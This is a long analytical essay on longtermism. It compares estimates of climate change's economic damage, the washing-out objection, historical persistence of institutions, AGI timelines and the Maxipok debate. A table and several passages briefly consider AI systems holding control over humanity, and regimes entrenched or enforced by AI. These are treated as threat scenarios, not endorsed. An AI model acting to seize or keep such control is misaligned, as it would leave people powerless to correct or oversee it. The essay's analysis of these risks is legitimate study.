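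The argument is incomplete for humanity as a whole. A country that falls behind can copy the leaders, but if warming slowed research in the leading countries, they would have nobody to copy. Allowing for this possibility raises Nath and his co-authors' estimate of the world's losses by 2099 by nearly one percentage point, though they say they have no direct evidence for it.

### Estimates from 5% to more than half

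Bottom-up studies add up separate kinds of damage, such as floods, poor harvests, deaths from heat and the cost of cooling buildings. In his 2022 review, Halstead found that these studies put the damage from 4°C of warming at about 5% of world output. They leave out tipping points and any effect on technological progress. Top-down studies estimate how temperature affects total output, and some of them find losses of about 25% at 4°C. Halstead trusts the bottom-up figures more because the top-down results vary widely with the choice of statistical model. On either estimate, he expects average income to be several times higher in 2100 than today.

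Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, reached much higher figures by using the temperature of the whole planet, oceans included, instead of each country's own. They argue that droughts, storms and extreme rain depend on global conditions, so a study of local temperature misses much of the harm. Natural causes such as volcanic eruptions and El Niño, an irregular warming of the Pacific, slightly raise and lower the global temperature. Scaled up to a rise of 1°C, such a change lowered world output by as much as 14%, with the largest loss after six years. From this, they infer that a permanent rise of 1°C would reduce output by more than 20%.

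In the January 2026 revision of their paper, they estimate that warming of 3°C by 2100 would leave output per person 53% lower than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 29–77%). They assume that warming affects the level of output, not its growth rate, so the figure doesn't depend on a small yearly loss building up indefinitely. If income would otherwise have grown by 2% a year from 2024, people in 2100 would still be about twice as rich as in 2024 after a 53% loss, and about as rich as in 2024 after a 77% loss.

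The result assumes that a short natural warm spell does the same kind of damage as decades of steady warming, which gives people much longer to adapt. The EDHEC Climate Institute considers the method a useful test of whether local studies miss harm that affects every country at once, but notes that it reveals little about how losses differ between places.

Another large estimate has not held up. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They projected that warming would cut incomes by 19% within 26 years and world output by 62% by 2100. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* notes that critics found serious problems with the study just after a network of central banks had used it to update its climate scenarios.

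One problem was the data for Uzbekistan, which showed output falling by 90% in 2000 and rebounding a decade later. According to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*, leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss for 2100 from 62% to 23%, and for 2050 from 19% to 6%.

The other problem was the study's estimate of its uncertainty. The study used data from regions within countries, and regions that share a national economy tend to boom and slump together, so fifty regions in one recession provide much less evidence than fifty separate recessions would. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that the study had underestimated its uncertainty for this kind of reason. Retraction Watch (2025) quotes his conclusion that the corrected results were not statistically significant.

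Kotz and his co-authors fixed the data, changed their method and estimated a loss of 17% instead of 19%, with wider uncertainty. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, so the authors retracted the paper that December and planned to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored many of the correlations he had pointed out.

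*The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, by Curtin and Burgess (2026), makes a broader criticism of top-down studies. The effect of heat on output differs between places and changes as people get richer and adapt, but there is too little data to estimate each difference separately. Researchers have to assume some of them away, and a few economic disasters or miracles can then drive the results. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* (2026), Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of the field, gives examples from Curtin and Burgess's replications. Dropping six observations from one famous study weakened its estimated effects by more than 20%, and Bilal and Känzig's main results were sensitive to El Niño. That second finding is disputed, because Bilal and Känzig had reported similar estimates with El Niño excluded. Curtin and Burgess don't deny that carbon emissions do harm, but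 they object to how precisely researchers claim to know the amount.

Other recent work supports the view that the damage persists but does not grow forever. Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming*, find that warming slows growth in rich and poor countries alike, but that losses build up only while temperatures keep rising. They estimate that an extra hundredth of a degree of warming each year lowers annual growth by 0.05 percentage points, which leaves income about 5% lower after a century. Nguyen (2026), in *Persistent Temperature, Capital Structure, and the Long-Run Level of Output*, finds larger long-run losses in economies that rely more on buildings, machines and other durable capital, which would put rich countries at risk too.

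None of this research can show whether a loss will last for thousands of years. Bilal and Känzig's longest series covers 160 years, and studies typically follow the effects of a hot year for about a decade. For example, ThePrint's *How climate change affects economic growth* reports a University of California study that found effects on growth in about 22% of countries over at least ten years. An effect that fades after a century and one that never fades would look much the same in such data.

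The carbon dioxide left 10,000 years after a release of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon would keep the planet a little over half a degree warmer. By a rough calculation, output would then be 1–2% lower if each degree still reduced it by as much as Nath and colleagues estimate for this century, and more than 10% lower at Bilal and Känzig's rate. But people would have had 10,000 years to move, breed new crops and redesign their buildings, or to remove the carbon dioxide, so even the smaller figure is probably too high.

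### Rebuilding in a hotter world

These forecasts of rising living standards assume that civilisation does not collapse. Halstead points out that a nuclear war or pandemic unrelated to climate change could cause a collapse, and the survivors would then have to rebuild in a less hospitable climate.

Survivors of a worldwide collapse would probably find it harder to recover in a warmer climate than in today's. Halstead expects people to eat well at 4°C of warming because farming will keep improving, but survivors might have lost their fertiliser factories, irrigation pumps and seed companies. In Nath and colleagues' model, a country recovers from a setback by learning from others, but after a worldwide collapse there might be no advanced country left to learn from. Survivors also couldn't remove carbon dioxide from the air until they had rebuilt much of their industry. If rebuilding took 1,000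 years, most of the warming could persist for most of that time.

A small population could, however, choose where to live. Heat does most harm in places that are already hot, and Nath and colleagues find that extra warmth slightly raises output where the average temperature is below about 13°C. A few million survivors could settle in parts of Canada, Russia or Patagonia that are now cool. They would still have books and tools, and they would already know that electricity and vaccines were possible, which earlier societies had to discover.

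For the long run, whether survivors recover at all matters much more than how long they take. If humanity has 200,000 years left, an extra 1,000 years of recovery takes up half a percent of that time. If civilisation has a 5% chance of collapsing for some other reason, and a hotter climate lowers the survivors' chance of ever rebuilding from 90% to 80%, the expected loss is also half a percent of the future's value, because 5% of 10% is 0.5%. These figures are invented, and nobody has good evidence about how much a hotter climate would lower the chance of rebuilding.

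A permanent failure to rebuild would be an existential catastrophe, so this danger counts as part of climate change's existential impact. Climate change would cause a trajectory change in the narrow sense only if it affected what kind of civilisation the survivors built. It might well do so, since it would influence where they lived and which cultures survived. But nobody can say now whether that civilisation would be better or worse than one rebuilt in a cooler world.

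### A longer time of perils

Extreme warming could also endanger a civilisation that never collapsed. Halstead argues that it would extend the "time of perils", in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but lack the political institutions to manage it.

Halstead is considering warming far beyond current forecasts. In some models, if carbon dioxide passed 1,200 parts per million, changes in clouds could add 8°C within years or decades, on top of the 5°C of warming that had already happened. The concentration was about 415 parts per million when he wrote. He finds it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die, and the survivors would have to live in an extremely hot world for millennia. But given the progress on emissions, he finds it hard to see a plausible way for concentrations to get that high.

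The length of the period matters because the risk adds up. If humanity has a 1% chance of destroying itself in each century, 2,000 extra years of danger reduce its chance of survival by 18%. At 0.1% a century, the reduction is 2%. The expected loss is this reduction multiplied by the chance of such extreme warming. If that chance is one in a thousand, even the 18% reduction becomes an expected loss of only about 0.02%.

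The argument also assumes that a hot, poor world would be slower to develop good institutions but not much slower to develop dangerous weapons. Hardship might slow both. A country struggling to feed its people would have less to spend on bioweapons research, although it could still fire the nuclear weapons it already had. If the danger comes mainly from new inventions, slower progress would spread the same risks over more years without adding to them.

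### The dispute over severity

Halstead built several models of the chance that heat itself would kill everyone, and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time. The obvious route to extinction is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming causes more warming until the planet is uninhabitable. Models suggest this would take at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and there isn't enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach that. The Earth has also been at least 17°C hotter than now several times without a runaway effect that killed all life.

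For indirect routes, such as a war between great powers, his best guess is again about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get the risk above 1 in 1,000. He warns that such models can give a false sense of precision, and that many of the numbers he had to use have almost no research behind them.

*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argues that researchers have neglected catastrophic outcomes, including societal collapse and human extinction. They worry that climate change could set off other disasters or make it harder to recover from them, but they don't claim that such outcomes are likely. Their paper is a reason to hold low estimates of the risk less confidently, and Halstead agrees that the indirect risks are under-researched.

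A critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later that year disputed MacAskill's claims about extreme warming. He had written in *What We Owe the Future* that even 15°C of warming would not be lethal to crops in most regions. The disagreement has limited bearing on the probability of catastrophe, because 15°C is far beyond what anyone expects. Halstead's central estimate is that burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would cause 7°C of warming, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5°C. The disagreement matters more for how much damage to expect in the unlikely hottest cases, where most of the risk of extinction would lie. Heat that doesn't kill a crop can still ruin the harvest or prevent farmers from working outside.

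Sceptics of low estimates also object that a model which leaves out war and mass migration cannot show that either is unlikely. Defenders answer that these disasters need a cause. If climate change starts wars by ruining harvests and incomes, and the models project only modest losses of both, few wars should follow. This is a good reply if the direct losses are modest. A loss of 5% of output would resemble many other drags on the economy that nobody expects to end civilisation. Bilal and Känzig's estimate of 53% would be a larger loss than the world economy suffered in the Great Depression, and it would be permanent.

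Halstead's low estimate of indirect risk therefore rests partly on his preference for bottom-up studies. Curtin and Burgess lend that preference some support, since they find the top-down estimates fragile. But if the top-down studies can't measure the damage, they can't show that it is small. The bottom-up studies, meanwhile, leave out the tipping points that worry Kemp and his colleagues. This evidence seems too weak to support a figure as low as 1 in 100,000. One in 1,000 is easier to defend as a cautious estimate, and it would mean an expected loss of 0.1% of the future's value.

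### Conflict and political institutions

Most research on climate and conflict concerns civil wars, because wars between countries have become rare since 1945. Researchers agree that climate has so far mattered much less than poverty and weak government, but they disagree strongly about the future. The most important link between climate and conflict is farming. When harvests fail in a poor country that depends on them, people lose their incomes and fighting becomes more likely.

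A civil war in one country would rarely affect humanity's long-run future, but a war between great powers could. Halstead thinks climate change would most plausibly lead to one through a civil war, and countries with civil conflicts do get into more military disputes with their neighbours. He finds it hard to see how climate change could be an important cause of war between the United States and either China or Russia. It could matter more between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but he thinks other causes of conflict matter much more there too. He concludes that someone who wants to prevent a great-power war should work directly on relations between those countries instead of on climate change.

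A war could have lasting political effects if it led people to create institutions that became permanent. Greaves and MacAskill suggested in a 2019 paper that a third world war might produce a world government, much as the second produced the United Nations, and that this government might last indefinitely. Climate change could contribute by making the war more likely, or by affecting which countries were strong enough to set the rules afterwards. But several unlikely things would have to happen in turn. If warming had a 1% chance of causing such a war, the war had a 10% chance of producing a world government, and that government had a 10% chance of lasting, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even then, nobody could predict whether the government would be better or worse than what would otherwise have existed.

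Climate might also shape institutions slowly, without a war. Hot countries tend to have weaker institutions today, but Nath and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether heat caused the weakness, and that even if it once did, the link may no longer hold.

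## Which of these effects would last

Scientists can estimate roughly how long sea levels will stay high, but not whether people ten thousand years from now will be worse off as a result. A permanent dictatorship made possible by AI would clearly matter, but there is no precedent to show that one could last.

| Case | What persists | For how long | What could undo it | Could people avoid it? | Is it clearly bad? |
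|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution enforced by AI | Its rules, and the values behind them | Perhaps millions of years, with no precedent | Flawed alignment, a stronger rival, its own amendment procedure | Yes, until AI controls the army and police | Depends on the constitution |
| Small group takes power with AI | The group's rule or its values | Usually decades in the past, unknown with AI | Plotters, rivals, a change of heart | Yes, while the group still needs other people | Very probably for a dictator, unclear for a dominant country |
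| AI systems hold control | Human powerlessness | Perhaps as long as civilisation | People regaining leverage | Unclear, because competition pushes towards it | Probably, but it depends on the AI's goals |
| First rules for digital minds and space | Who owns resources and who can vote | Decades for most laws, perhaps indefinitely for borders between stars | Repeal, conquest, drifting values | Yes, mainly by waiting | Depends on the rule |
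| Carbon dioxide, sea level and species loss | Warmth, high seas, missing species | 10,000 years or more for seas, perhaps 10 million for biodiversity | Carbon removal, but very little for lost species | Partly | Yes at first, much less clear later |
| Lost growth and harder recovery | Lower output, or a failure to rebuild | Probably until people adapt | Adaptation, new technology, carbon removal | Partly | Yes, but the lasting part may be small |

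These durations are different kinds of estimates. Sea-level rise has already begun, and physics and the geological record show that it will continue. The figures for AI describe how long an arrangement might last if somebody built it and it worked, and the chance of that may be small.

Only the avoidable part of an effect counts. On the IPCC's figures, the sea would rise by 6–7 m over 10,000 years even if warming peaked at 1.5°C. A peak of 3°C would add another 3–18 m.

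### The washing-out objection in full

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives reasons to think that the expected effects of actions fade over time. Political and economic experts sometimes predict little better than chance. Forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, and nobody has a set of checkable forecasts that reach more than a century ahead. Societies may also be mathematically chaotic, so a difference too small to measure today could produce a completely different outcome later. Tarsney finds hardly anyone in history who correctly foresaw the effects of their own choices even centuries ahead, except perhaps the founders of some family fortunes.

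The objector denies that people can find effects that are lasting, predictable and important all at once. Lasting, predictable effects are easy to produce if they don't have to matter. Someone who points a red laser at the night sky can be fairly sure that some of its light will still be crossing empty space in a billion years, and that the light would have been green if she had used a green laser.

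An attempt to change the trajectory could fail because the world doesn't stay in the state that people put it in. For example, a parliament may pass a good law that a later one repeals. The attempt could also fail even if the state persists. Suppose one country comes to dominate the world and still does so a million years later, but its government keeps swinging unpredictably between kindness and cruelty. If its rival would have done the same, the choice between them had a permanent effect but made no difference to expected value. Tarsney calls this possibility "Neutral Attractors". It is a serious problem for the claims that it matters which country wins the race to superintelligence and who first settles a star.

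Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models a donor whose information about a project's effects gets noisier the further ahead she looks. The noisier the information, the less it should change her prior beliefs. If the noise grows quickly enough, a project that appears to do good forever has only a finite expected value, which may be lower than that of a project with immediate benefits.

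Greaves and MacAskill reply that society has options besides acting on today's forecasts. It could pay for research into which effects last, or keep money in a fund until somebody finds a good use for it. To defeat longtermism altogether, the objector must be nearly certain that no such opportunity exists now and that nobody will ever discover one. This reply is a good defence of research and saving, but it doesn't support any of the six cases in particular.

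### Tarsney's model of later events

Tarsney measures how fast an effect would have to fade for the objection to succeed. In his model, a project tries to put the world into a better state, and the benefit lasts until some later event makes the project irrelevant. He calls such events "exogenous nullifying events". For example, if people prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, but a war kills everyone 50,000 years later, stopping the pandemic makes no difference after the war. A good event can also cancel the effect. If the pandemic had killed everyone and another intelligent species had then evolved and built a civilisation, the world would have recovered without the project.

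The project's expected value is

EV = p ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

- p is how much the project raises the probability that the world is in the better state 1,000 years from now, which is when t starts.
- v(t) is how much better that state is than the alternative, per year, at time t.
- r is the average number of cancelling events per year, so e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t.

If an effect has the same chance r of ending each year, it lasts 1/r years on average. That is 50 years at 2% a year, the rate at which monarchies have collapsed, and a million years at one in a million a year.

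Tarsney then compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would very slightly raise humanity's chance of survival. To estimate this increase, p, he assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He deliberately makes this estimate far too pessimistic so that his assumptions don't favour longtermism.

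If people stay on Earth and produce six billion years of healthy life annually, as Tarsney assumes, the research is worth p times six billion, or 0.00012 healthy years for each year its effect lasts. The effect would have to last about 83 million years to add up to 10,000 healthy years. Cancelling events would therefore have to happen less than about 0.000000012 times a year, the threshold that Thornley's *Summary* gives for the later version of the paper. For an Earthbound civilisation, they are probably more frequent than that.

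The result is very different if people settle the stars. Tarsney assumes they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. The research is then the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 a year, which means its effect has to last only about 7,400 years on average. Tarsney thinks this rate is towards the high end of what is plausible.

Less pessimistic assumptions change the Earthbound result too. If the research cut the risk by one in ten billion, and the future Earth supported a hundred times as much value as today's, r would only have to be below about 0.006.

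Tarsney admits that the case for the research may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Suppose people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling space. If they do, suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million, and a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10²⁵ lives at a time. According to Thornley, the research would then be worth over a hundred billion times as much as the health programmes. Many people suspect that a method of choosing is flawed if it gives such unlikely outcomes so much weight.

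Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, shows how easily such results change. He makes up odds that a $100,000 donation will lead to extra people more than a billion years from now. If the chance of a trillion extra people is one in a trillion, and each tenfold larger number is ten times less likely, the donation is worth 39 lives, counting outcomes up to 10⁵⁰ people. If the first chance is instead one in ten quadrillion, and each tenfold larger number is twenty times less likely, the donation is worth 0.0002 of a life. Nobody can measure which odds are closer to the truth.

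Tarsney's model covers institutions and values as well as survival. He expects r, the rate at which later events cancel a change's effect, to be higher for institutions and values, because a later generation can abolish an institution or create one that an earlier generation failed to create. He wrote this in 2020, and much of the argument for AI lock-in since then amounts to a claim that machines could make r very low for institutions too.

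Nobody knows r for an AI-enforced regime, and this uncertainty greatly affects how long we should expect one to last. Suppose such a regime has a 99% chance of being fragile, with a 1% annual risk of collapse, and a 1% chance of being robust, with an annual risk of one in a million. It will most likely collapse within a couple of centuries, but its expected duration is still about 10,000 years, nearly all of which comes from the 1% chance that it is robust. The fact that most regimes would fall is therefore not enough reason to dismiss lock-in, though the case for taking it seriously relies heavily on a small probability that is very hard to check.

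Space settlement could also increase what is at stake in the AI case, because a regime could spread with its civilisation. But higher sea levels from climate change would affect only Earth, where a shrinking share of people would live.

### Not knowing whether an effect is good

Knowing that an effect is certain to last doesn't help people decide what to do if nobody can tell whether it is good or bad. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and it applies to climate change because the effects on wild animals are hard to judge as good or bad.

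Warming will change the number and kinds of wild animals. Many animals produce hundreds or thousands of young, most of which soon starve or get eaten. A planet with fewer animals might be better if those short lives contain more suffering than pleasure, but it would be worse if most animals have lives worth living. It is also unclear whether warming will raise or lower the number of animals, since heat may empty some habitats while plants and insects spread into parts of the Arctic. Wild animals vastly outnumber people, so someone who gives animal welfare much weight could accept that climate change harms people and still have no idea whether it is bad on balance. Tarsney faces the same difficulty in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). He leaves animals out of his model, and writes in a note to the published version that one could argue for either a good or a bad effect of future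 civilisation on them.

Schwitzgebel thinks people are equally clueless about everything more than a billion years away. To illustrate this, he gives an argument for starting a nuclear war, which he doesn't endorse. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but frightens any survivors into taking more care, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He thinks anyone can tell a story like this and put numbers on it, and that longtermists' own stories are no better supported.

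This argument works only if the good and bad possibilities balance almost perfectly. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that odds of 50.1% to 49.9% could still give longtermists a reason to act, because the stakes are so large. Greaves and MacAskill think the odds are clearly uneven in some cases. Work to make AI safer might backfire, but they think it is too pessimistic to insist that failure of this kind is as likely as success.

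Greaves and MacAskill give more attention to considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have paid for a violent campaign to spread Christianity and never considered speeding up science. People today may be making a mistake just as large. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a person can set aside some probability for "everything I haven't thought of" and still act reasonably on her best estimate. This is a fair defence of the person, but it doesn't make her estimate any more reliable.

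This problem affects some cases much less than others. A ruler who tortures his enemies does harm under almost any moral view, and learning more about the distant future is unlikely to change that. It is far harder to say whether an American-led world would be better than a Chinese-led one after a million years. Schwitzgebel's argument is also compatible with concern about rising seas, because ten thousand years is very short compared with a billion. He supports much of what longtermists propose for the next several hundred years.

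### How long things have lasted so far

Caste in India is among the best examples of a lasting social arrangement. The geneticist David Reich reports in *Who We Are and How We Got Here* that many Indian groups have married almost entirely among themselves for thousands of years. For some, the rate of intermarriage with neighbours must have been below 1%. Genetic differences between groups in the same village are typically two to three times as large as those between northern and southern Europeans.

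Each generation taught the rules of caste to the next, with no machine to enforce them. It is less clear that history could easily have gone another way. Ancient Persia, Greece and Rome seem to have had weaker systems of hereditary classes, which died out, so caste may have depended on particular events in India. Conditions there may instead have made it very hard to avoid. Even 3,000 years would be only 1.5% of the 200,000 years humanity may have left.

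The American Constitution has a much shorter record but a clearer link to what particular people intended. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill offers it only as a possible case of permanent influence, because the founders' values would still have to survive the arrival of superintelligence. So far they have lasted about 250 years, roughly an eighth of one percent of 200,000 years. People also remember the Constitution because it survived, whereas the median autocratic regime since 1946 lasted 14 years.

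Greaves and MacAskill give some less famous examples. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with part of the money to be paid out after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. The King's School in Canterbury dates from 597. If such institutions had a 2% chance of failing each year, the school would have had less than a one in a trillion chance of surviving until now, so some institutions must have a much lower risk of failure. But a school can survive without doing what its founders wanted, and nobody has counted all the medieval schools that closed.

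Economists have tried to measure persistence more systematically. In 2011 Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon compared modern surveys with records of the African slave trades. They found that people whose ancestors belonged to heavily raided ethnic groups trust others less today, including their own relatives and neighbours. If the slave trades caused this mistrust, their effects have lasted for more than a century after the trades ended.

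The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many findings of this kind. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so a map of almost anything in the past will resemble a map of something in the present. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. The noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. Impressive statistics linking the distant past to the present can therefore be very weak evidence of a lasting effect, though this doesn't prove that any particular finding is false, and Nunn and Wantchekon checked theirs with several other methods.

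There is good historical evidence that effects can last for centuries, weaker evidence that they can last for a few thousand years, and none that they can last longer. This evidence comes from a world in which people lived for at most about a century and nobody could copy a mind. People who believe in AI lock-in expect those conditions to change, so the evidence can neither support nor refute their view.

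### An illustrative climate calculation

Suppose climate change makes life 5% worse for 10,000 years, after which the damage stops, and that the quality of life would otherwise have stayed constant. The total loss equals the value of 500 years of civilisation. How much this matters depends on how long humanity would have lasted.

| Length of humanity's future | Share of its value lost |
|---|---|
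| 200,000 years | 1 in 400 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50 million years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 2 million |

Halstead's best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of indirectly causing an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would take away humanity's whole future, so the expected loss is about 1/100,000 of that future, however long it would have been. This is a greater loss than the long period of damage only if humanity would otherwise last more than 50 million years. Halstead struggles to get the risk above 1 in 1,000, and at that level the threshold is 500,000 years.

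These are not forecasts, and a 5% loss for 10,000 years is probably too pessimistic. If life improved over time, the early damage would also be a smaller share of the total.

Species loss could matter more than the floods, provided that people miss the species at all. If their absence made life only 0.1% worse until biodiversity recovered 10 million years later, the loss would equal 10,000 years of civilisation, twenty times as much as in the first example. That is still 1 part in 100,000 of a billion-year future.

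A permanent effect can matter as much as these even if it is unlikely. Suppose an AI-enforced regime would make the whole future 5% worse. If the future lasts 10 million years, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that regime is as bad in expectation as the 10,000 years of climate damage. If the future lasts a billion years, a 1 in 100,000 chance is as bad.

### AGI could arrive long before most of the sea-level rise

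When MacAskill wrote his essay in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. In July 2026, its forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute are more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, they expect it around 2050. Their demanding definition requires the AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

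At the recent rate, sea level will rise about 2 cm by 2032 and about 9 cm by 2050. It is expected to rise by metres over the next 10,000 years, and nearly all of that would come after 2050. If either AGI forecast is roughly right, people will live through most of climate change alongside AGI or under its control.

AGI might make global warming easier to reverse, though this is conjecture. Today's economy would need many centuries to pay for removing enough carbon dioxide to bring temperatures back down. An economy a hundred times as large, with robots to build and run the machines, might do it in decades, perhaps soon enough to save most of Greenland's ice. That would require AGI, very rapid growth and someone willing to fund the removal.

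AI could also raise emissions. A one-gigawatt data centre running entirely on gas would emit roughly 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so adding 1% to the world's emissions would take more than a hundred of them. An industrial boom after AGI could add far more if it ran on coal and gas, although the supply of fossil fuel would eventually limit the damage.

Climate change might affect who holds power when AGI arrives. After several failed harvests, for example, a government might take emergency powers and still have them when it gains control of an AI army. Nobody has good evidence about how likely this is. Climate change's role is probably limited, because on current policies the world will warm by only about another 0.1°C by 2032 and 0.5°C by 2050. Cutting emissions now would barely change those figures, so food reserves would probably do more than climate policy to prevent this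 sequence of events.

Whoever controls advanced AI may decide whether climate damage is permanent, and this could be the most important link between AI and climate change for the long run. Carbon removal can reverse warming only if powerful people or systems want it to. A regime that didn't care about coastal cities or coral reefs could leave the planet hot for as long as it ruled. Even a well-meaning regime couldn't bring back lost species without samples, so there is a strong case for collecting tissue from threatened species even if AGI is close.

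### How much this century might settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. As an illustration, a future equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 has a variance of 2,500. The expected variance would fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling which value the future has, and otherwise changed nothing. It would fall by about as much if the century were certain to shift the probability of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21%.

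He thinks extinction and AI takeover account for the smaller part of this fall. That is a strong claim, because it implies that most of what will be decided this century is which future humanity gets if it avoids both.

In the essay, MacAskill argues for the claims behind this estimate but not for the number itself. He thinks AGI is likely this century and will more likely than not set off explosive technological growth. He then considers it fairly likely that power will become concentrated and that those who have it will try to keep it. He doesn't give a probability for each step or show how they combine. If AGI had a 90% chance, explosive growth a 60% chance after that, and lasting control another 60%, the product would be 32%. The two 60% figures are invented to give a result near a third. With 50% and 25% instead, the result would be 11%, and a reader of the essay could reasonably choose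 either pair.

A fall in variance also doesn't mean that anyone can influence the outcome. If two equally matched countries race to build superintelligence and one wins by luck, the future may become much more certain even though no one could steer it. MacAskill's estimate would support work on trajectory changes only to the extent that people can shift the odds beforehand and know which outcome to favour.

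## Whether reducing existential risk is enough of a goal

Preventing existential catastrophes may be too narrow a goal if this century will mostly determine what kind of future the survivors get. Under the Maxipok rule, anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which Bostrom defines as any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone following this rule never has to compare one OK outcome with another.

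### Why Maxipok would follow from Dichotomy

The choice among OK outcomes matters little if they are all about equally good. In their January 2026 paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi therefore treat Dichotomy as the main defence of Maxipok. As they define it, Dichotomy is the view that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can produce a future outside these two clusters.

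Suppose every surviving future is worth between 99 and 100, and a future with an existential catastrophe is worth 0. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points then adds about 5 points of expected value, while no improvement to surviving futures could add more than 1. So the best projects overall would have to be among the best at preventing catastrophe.

This also requires that people can change the risk meaningfully, which MacAskill and Assadi grant. If the best safety project could cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would add 0.1, and raising surviving futures from 99 to 99.2 would be worth nearly twice as much. So even under Dichotomy, Maxipok is a good rule only if the top cluster is narrow compared with what safety work can achieve.

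### Whether good societies would converge

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course, much as a planet's gravity pulls in objects that come close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would eventually achieve perhaps 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind. The better counterexample to Dichotomy is a dictator who does some good but stops well short of the best, and nothing seems to rule him out. A dictator who wasted everything would not refute Dichotomy, because his future would belong in the worthless cluster.

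An economic argument for convergence starts from the fact that people benefit less from each additional unit they spend on themselves. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is 1,000 ln(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. She spends her first 1,000 units on herself. After that, each unit adds more to her satisfaction if she spends it on doing good, so if she has a million units, she spends 99.9% of them that way. In a very rich future, people with even a weak wish to do good could therefore devote most of the world's resources to it.

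The Forethought paper objects that some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied. People might want to live as long as possible or collect as many galaxies as they can. Their idea of doing good might also be to build endless temples to their god.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, gives further reasons for doubt. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any aim. Advanced technology would let people pursue their final aims much more precisely, and those aims differ. A life designed for maximum pleasure might be an unchanging state of bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which would seem a failure to someone who thinks wellbeing consists of getting what one wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people who start from the same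 spot are still close after 10 metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

Superintelligent advisers would correct the factual mistakes that cause some moral disagreements. But people might choose advisers who shared their starting beliefs, as politicians do now. Past moral progress is also a weak guide to the future, because much of it came from mistreated people protesting on their own behalf. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't protest, and neither could digital minds trained not to complain.

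MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful that some groups will find good values and trade with the rest. Groups that cared about different things could each give up what they valued less. That might produce a very good future without general agreement, unless some groups used threats to get their way.

### A ceiling on value

Near-best futures might also be common because there is a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth restored to its natural beauty. They admit that, intuitively, no future seems good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

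If value rises with total wellbeing, W, along a curve that flattens out, such as tanh(W), then a utopia with a W of 3 would have a value of 0.995 out of a possible 1. A civilisation ten times as large would add only half a percent. Humanity would then have little to gain beyond reaching some decent future.

The limit has to be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close already. On this view, the value of helping someone today depends on how much happiness there was in ancient societies and how much there is among aliens, though neither seems relevant. If the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing, anything people do moves it such a tiny distance along the curve that the curve is almost straight over that distance, so people should act much as if there were no limit.

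MacAskill and Assadi's strongest reply is that there is probably no limit to how bad suffering can make the future, even if there is a limit to how good the future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims, for example, seems about ten times as bad. Futures in which humanity survives could therefore range from wonderful to appalling, and making an appalling one less bad could be the best thing anyone could do.

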